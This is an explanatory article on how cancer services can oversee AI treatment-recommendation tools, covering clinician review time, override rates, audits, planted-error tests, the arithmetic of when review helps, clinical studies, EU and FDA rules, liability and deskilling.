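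| Sorting of symptom reports | A nurse | All escalated reports and a sample of the others |
| Filing of faxed documents | Office staff | The patient's identity |

The sample of other symptom reports is essential because a nurse who reads only the escalated ones will never see a missed emergency.

The service has to schedule time for clinicians to review recommendations. If a tool makes 2,000 treatment recommendations a year, or about 40 a week, and each check takes ten minutes, oncologists need almost seven hours a week. Ten minutes is an invented figure, and researchers have recorded much longer times for a full check. If the schedule doesn't include enough time for this, clinicians will approve many recommendations without checking them.

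Someone on duty must be able to switch the tool off without asking the vendor or waiting for a committee. The service should decide in advance what justifies switching it off, such as one confirmed error that could have killed a patient. Staff also need to know how to run clinics without the tool the same day.

Finally, the service needs to log each recommendation. The log should contain the model version, the patient data the tool received, its answer and sources, the clinician's provisional plan, the final decision and the reason for that decision. Indurlal told the panel that being able to trace how a tool reached a recommendation is as important as the recommendation itself.

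### What override rates show

The override rate, or the share of recommendations that clinicians depart from, is easy to calculate from the log and hard to interpret. In this invented example, two services each review 1,000 recommendations and override 20 of them:

| | Good tool, attentive reviewers | Poor tool, inattentive reviewers |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong recommendations | 20 | 100 |
| Wrong recommendations overridden | 18 | 15 |
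| Right recommendations overridden | 2 | 5 |
| Total overrides | 20 | 20 |
| Errors left after review | 4 | 90 |

Both services have an override rate of 2%, but the second leaves more than 20 times as many errors uncorrected. A manager who saw only the override rate might think both were doing well.

A high rate is ambiguous too. The tool may be poor, clinicians may distrust good advice, or the tool may keep recommending a drug the hospital can't obtain. The recorded reasons help distinguish these explanations.

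Changes in the override rate and differences between oncologists are more informative than the rate's level. If one oncologist overrides 8% of recommendations and a colleague with similar patients overrides none, someone should look at both sets of decisions. If the rate doubles in a week, the vendor may have changed the model. Reading times can also be useful, since an oncologist who accepts 50 long recommendations in five seconds each has not checked them. A long reading time is weaker evidence of checking, because she may have left the window open while answering the phone.

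### Auditing accepted advice

An audit needs a random sample of accepted recommendations, because these include any wrong advice that clinicians failed to notice. Investigating overrides, as many services would because they look like problems, can't reveal those errors. For each sampled case, an independent specialist should choose a treatment from the original record before seeing the AI's advice or the clinician's decision. Otherwise, the specialist is open to the same bias as the reviewer.

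Auditing both overridden and accepted recommendations lets the service estimate how well its clinicians review. Suppose they override 87 of 1,000 recommendations. Auditors examine all 87 and find that the AI was wrong in 60 and right in 27. They also examine 200 of the 913 accepted recommendations and find that nine were wrong, which suggests about 41 wrong among all 913.

- **Wrong advice caught:** 60 ÷ (60 + 41), or about 59%
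- **Right advice overturned:** 27 ÷ (27 + 872), or about 3%

The first estimate is rough because nine errors in 200 cases could reflect a true error rate of about 2% to 8% among the accepted recommendations. The clinicians may therefore have caught from about 45% to 75% of the wrong advice. Auditing more accepted cases would narrow that range. The auditors can also be wrong, and some of the 27 overturned recommendations may have been one of two defensible choices.

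### Planted errors and fresh ratings

When an AI tool rarely makes mistakes, an audit may find too few to show whether clinicians notice them. The service can instead plant errors in the AI's advice for fictional patients and ask clinicians to review it as they normally would. Running these tests in a training copy of the record system keeps the errors out of real patients' care. Clinicians should know that the service runs such checks, but not which session contains the errors.

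These checks work best for finding specific weaknesses. If clinicians catch most outdated drugs but few missing biomarkers, the service can add a required biomarker field to the review screen. The overall catch rate is only a rough estimate. If clinicians catch 24 of 40 planted errors, the measured rate is 60%, but the true rate could be anywhere from about 43% to 75%.

Even with both checks, the service needs a new expert rating when the tool or medical knowledge changes. It can keep a set of past cases and run the old and new model versions on all of them before switching. When a guideline changes, the service has to update the reference answers first, or the tool will lose points for following the new guideline. Cancer guidelines change several times a year, so most services can't realistically rate the full set after every revision. They can rate the affected cases each time and repeat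 the full set after a model change.

This depends on knowing when the model changes, so the contract should require the vendor to give notice of each update and, if possible, let the service delay it.

### When review adds errors

Review can also make decisions worse overall. Suppose reviewers catch 60% of wrong advice and wrongly overturn 3% of right advice. For 1,000 recommendations, the result depends on how often the AI is wrong:

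| | AI wrong in 10% | AI wrong in 2% |
|---|---|---|
| Errors before review | 100 | 20 |
| Wrong recommendations that reviewers miss | 40 | 8 |
| Right recommendations that reviewers overturn | 27 | 29 |
| Errors after review | 67 | 37 |

Clinician review prevents a third of the weaker tool's errors but nearly doubles the number of errors with the better tool, because only 20 of the better tool's 1,000 recommendations are wrong and reviewers can mistakenly overturn any of the other 980.

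If *e* is the AI's error rate, *c* the share of wrong advice caught and *f* the share of right advice overturned, then:

error rate after review = e × (1 − c) + (1 − e) × f

Review breaks even when this equals *e*, which happens at:

e = f ÷ (c + f) = 0.03 ÷ 0.63 ≈ 4.8%

Below that error rate, review adds more errors than it removes. The calculation assumes that every caught error leads to a right plan and every overturned correct recommendation leads to a wrong one. If clinicians correct only 80% of the errors they catch, the break-even rate rises to about 5.9%. If instead only one in three overturned correct recommendations leads to a worse plan, because the clinician often picks another good treatment, the break-even rate falls to about 1.6%, and reviewing the better tool becomes slightly beneficial.

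The rates also have to stay the same for both tools, which is unlikely. Clinicians who work with a very reliable tool may catch a smaller share of its errors but also overturn its good advice less often. If they caught 30% of errors and overturned 0.5% of good advice, the better tool's 20 errors would become about 19.

The calculation also counts all errors as equally severe, and accounting for severity can reverse its conclusion. With the better tool, reviewers prevent 12 errors and cause about 29. Review still does more good than harm if the prevented errors are, on average, more than about 2.5 times as harmful as the ones it causes. This would be true if the 12 were fatal drug interactions and the 29 were slightly less convenient treatments. With the weaker tool, reviewers prevent 60 errors and cause 27, but patients are worse off if reviewers mostly catch trivial mistakes and replace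 good treatments with dangerous ones.

A service can often reduce errors by choosing which cases clinicians review. Suppose 14 of the better tool's 20 errors occur in 200 complicated cases, such as patients with missing biomarkers or heart failure. If clinicians review only those cases, they miss about six of the 14 errors and overturn about six correct recommendations. With the six errors in the other 800 cases, the total is about 17, compared with 20 without review and 37 if clinicians review every case. This works only if the service can identify complicated cases without relying on the AI to flag them.

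### What studies of clinicians and AI together show

Studies also suggest that clinicians using AI don't always do better than the AI alone. In *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) combined results from ten peer-reviewed studies that compared clinicians using LLMs with clinicians working alone. The finding comes from the studies that also tested the AI by itself.

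Evidence on whether LLMs help clinicians is thin. Two studies measured diagnostic or interpretation accuracy, and their combined estimate was 1.59 times higher with an LLM (95% confidence interval 0.08 to 32.74), which is compatible with LLMs making clinicians far less or far more accurate. Another two studies used scores that combined diagnosis and management, and these rose by 4.88 percentage points with an LLM (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 9.12). However, the predicted result of a similar new study ranged from a fall of about 32 points to a gain of about 41.

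Wang and colleagues found no overall time saving in three studies. Documentation quality improved, but factual error rates remained high, at about 26% to 36%. The evidence therefore doesn't support adopting an LLM to save time, or using one without allowing time to check its output.

*The Effect of LLM Assistance on Diagnostic Accuracy* (Feuerriegel, 2025) covers 15 studies with 498 physicians and reports that LLM assistance improved their accuracy by 0.20 standard deviations, usually considered a small effect. The comparison was with physicians working without an LLM, so the result supports giving physicians the tool but doesn't show whether they improve on its answers.

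A 2024 meta-analysis covered 106 experiments, at least 20 of them in medicine. According to Medical Economics, it found that adding AI improved results when humans were better than the AI at the task, but when the AI was better, adding a human made results worse than the AI's alone. epocrates describes radiology as an exception, where physicians and AI work best together because AI alone has not reliably beaten physicians.

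These findings make arithmetic sense, since a more accurate AI produces more right answers that reviewers could mistakenly overturn. They don't show that a cancer service should remove its clinicians. Most of the experiments were outside medicine, and nobody has shown that an AI working alone chooses cancer treatments for real patients better than oncologists do.

### Why keep the clinician

Patients can supply facts that the record lacks. In the illustrative breast cancer case, the woman mentioned her new antibiotic, and no model, however accurate, could have found the drug interaction from the record alone.

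Facts missing from the record also change the calculation. Suppose the better tool's advice is wrong in 20 of 1,000 cases when judged on the record, and in another 30 because the record lacks a relevant fact, so its real error rate is 5%. If clinicians catch 60% of the first kind of error and, by talking to patients, 90% of the second, the total falls from 50 errors to about 40, even though they also overturn 3% of the correct advice. Experts who rate the advice using only written records would miss the 30 additional errors, which would make clinician review look unnecessary.

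Patients' wishes are another reason for clinician oversight. A tool could ask the 78-year-old man with lymphoma how much he values staying out of the hospital, but his answer may change once a doctor explains what each treatment involves. According to Medical Economics, the American College of Physicians holds that AI should complement clinicians' decision-making, not replace it.

A clinician can also be held accountable for the decision. She can explain it to the patient, defend it to colleagues and lose her license over it. Accountability is valuable, but it doesn't improve accuracy by itself. Patients are no safer when an oncologist signs 40 recommendations that she had no time to read, even though she is responsible for them.

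### The EU AI Act

European Union law requires human oversight of AI systems it classifies as high-risk. According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, which gives the text as of July 27, 2026, developers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The developer builds some safeguards into the software and identifies others for the organization using it, such as a hospital, to carry out.

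People who oversee the system must be able to understand its limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and interrupt the system through a "stop" button or a similar procedure. The article names automation bias and requires that overseers be able to "remain aware" of this tendency to over-rely on output, particularly when a system gives recommendations.

Requiring awareness of automation bias is a modest demand, given the evidence. The physicians in the first Lahore trial had 20 hours of training in LLMs and still did worse when given flawed advice. Article 14 doesn't set a minimum share of errors that overseers must catch, or require hospitals to measure the share they do catch. It requires at least two people to confirm certain biometric identifications, but doesn't require a second reviewer for cancer treatment recommendations. Johannes Walter, a researcher quoted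 in IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs*, warns that too many people treat human oversight as a cure-all.

Article 14 doesn't yet apply to medical AI. A 2026 set of amendments, the Digital Omnibus, postponed the high-risk rules, which had a general start date of August 2, 2026, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* now gives these dates:

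- **December 2, 2027:** high-risk uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as certain systems in employment and education
- **August 2, 2028:** high-risk AI in products that other EU safety laws already regulate

The law firm Reed Smith confirms that medical devices belong to the second group. Software that recommends treatment for a particular patient often counts as a medical device, so 2028 is the more relevant date for most tools in this field.

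The rules may change before then. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explains that the European Commission can limit the Act's requirements where another law already has equivalent ones for AI. A separate Commission proposal from December 2025 would make medical device law the main framework, according to the law firm Taylor Wessing. On December 3, 2026, the European Parliament's health committee supported removing duplicate requirements, according to Calea Europeană's *PE sprijină stimularea inovării și dezvoltarea de noi dispozitive medicale*. The committee, whose position is not law, also wants health institutions to have rules on documentation and human oversight for high-risk devices.

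### The FDA's guidance

US law makes clinician review part of the test for whether software is a medical device at all. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) explains its interpretation in *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), nonbinding guidance that it issued on January 29. Decision-support software is not a device if it meets four conditions:

1. It doesn't analyze medical images, signals from laboratory instruments, or patterns such as genetic sequences.
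2. It displays or analyzes medical information, such as a diagnosis, a laboratory result or a guideline.
3. It supports a health professional's decision without replacing or directing her judgment.
4. It lets her independently review the basis for each recommendation, so that she doesn't rely primarily on the software.

Two FDA examples show how fine the distinctions are. Software can qualify as a non-device if an oncologist enters a lung cancer patient's result from an authorized EGFR test and the software lists the approved drugs for that result. Software that reads a file of genetic variants from a sequencing machine and recommends approved drugs is a device, because it analyzes a pattern.

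The FDA recommends that developers meet the fourth condition by stating which patient data the software needs and describing in plain language how they built and tested it. The software should also point out missing or unexpected data. The agency gives the example of a tool that ranks chemotherapy drugs using a database of clinical studies, provides the full study reports and shows which studies best match the patient. A similar tool for depression is a device because it does neither of the last two things.

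The FDA says that automation bias increases when users must act urgently, so software for critical, time-sensitive decisions can't meet the fourth condition. Most cancer treatment decisions aren't urgent in that sense, but an oncologist who has days to choose a drug may have only minutes between patients to check the AI's advice. In its examples, the FDA simply expects the professional to have enough time.

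Software can meet the fourth condition by giving clinicians the sources they need to review the basis for its recommendations, even if nobody opens them. The FDA suggests that some developers may need to test whether users can review this basis in practice, but does not require it. No device regulator checks the accuracy of software that meets all four conditions before it is sold, so patients depend even more on the cancer service's own ratings and audits.

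### Who is liable

Clinicians who use these tools expect to bear most of the legal risk. Blakely told the panel in Gallagher's report that it was unclear whether software makers would share liability. Larry Bilbrey of OneOncology, a network of oncology practices, described a recent contract with the AI company Anthropic that placed no liability on the vendor. He expects the risk to shift to practices and clinicians as such terms spread. These are the panelists' views, not court rulings, and a contract between a vendor and a practice doesn't necessarily determine what an injured patient can claim.

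The oncologist Travis Osterman described a related problem, the "medical student paradox", in the slides *AI in Cancer Care* (2026). Even if an AI's advice is as good as a great medical student's, the physician keeps the same malpractice risk and has the added work of assessing the advice. A tool this accurate may therefore impress clinicians without saving them work.

Liability gives clinicians a reason to check AI recommendations, but it doesn't help them spot errors or give them more time. It may also lead oncologists to reject good advice because they fear blame for following a machine, or to accept bad advice because they fear having to explain an override. A service can reduce both fears by treating a documented, reasonable decision as good practice whether or not it follows the AI. Before signing a contract, it should also ask its insurer whether the policy covers errors that begin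 with AI advice.

### Loss of skill

Reviewers need to be able to do the work they check. Blakely worries that clinicians who rely entirely on AI will lose skills, much as her children can't find their way without GPS. The best-known evidence comes from a 2025 colonoscopy study by Budzyń and colleagues, which Sánchez reviews. AI tools for colonoscopy mark possible polyps on the video screen while an endoscopist examines the bowel.

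The study covered 19 experienced endoscopists at four centers in Poland. The researchers compared colonoscopies that these doctors did without AI in the three months before their centers introduced it with those they did without AI in the three months after. The doctors found an adenoma, a growth that can become cancer, in 28.4% of colonoscopies before (226 of 795) and 22.4% after (145 of 648).

The fall is unlikely to be due to chance alone, but the study had no control group. Sánchez points out that the patients, the season or an existing trend could explain some of it. Doctors may also have chosen which patients to examine without AI, although the difference remained after the researchers adjusted for recorded factors.

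A Norwegian trial found no such loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 endoscopists through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI. They measured how often the doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimeters:

| Endoscopists | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
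| Inexperienced (7) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced (6) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

AI helped the inexperienced doctors while they used it. After the researchers removed it, neither group differed significantly from where it had started.

The two studies don't necessarily conflict. The Polish doctors were still using AI for other patients when they did the unassisted examinations, whereas the Norwegians had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss of skill may disappear once the AI is gone. If so, the loss would still matter to a service that uses AI every day, because its clinicians need to notice errors while they use it.

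The Norwegian result also does not rule out a real loss. Its confidence interval for the experienced doctors includes a fall from 28.3% to about 23%, nearly as large as the Polish one. Three of the inexperienced doctors did 25 or fewer colonoscopies in the last phase, and the mix of patients changed between phases.

Spotting a polyp on a moving image is a different skill from choosing a cancer treatment, so neither study shows how quickly an oncologist's judgment might decline. Even a moderate decline would matter. If reviewers caught 40% of wrong advice instead of 60%, the weaker tool in the earlier example would leave 87 errors after review instead of 67, and the break-even error rate would rise from 4.8% to about 7%.

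If oncologists write provisional plans before seeing the AI's advice, independent specialists can score a sample of those plans each year against the guidelines in force at the time. A steady decline in the same oncologists' scores, on cases of similar difficulty, could be an early sign that they are losing the ability to work without the tool. The service could then schedule regular sessions without AI. Trainees may need such sessions from the start because they have not yet acquired that ability.
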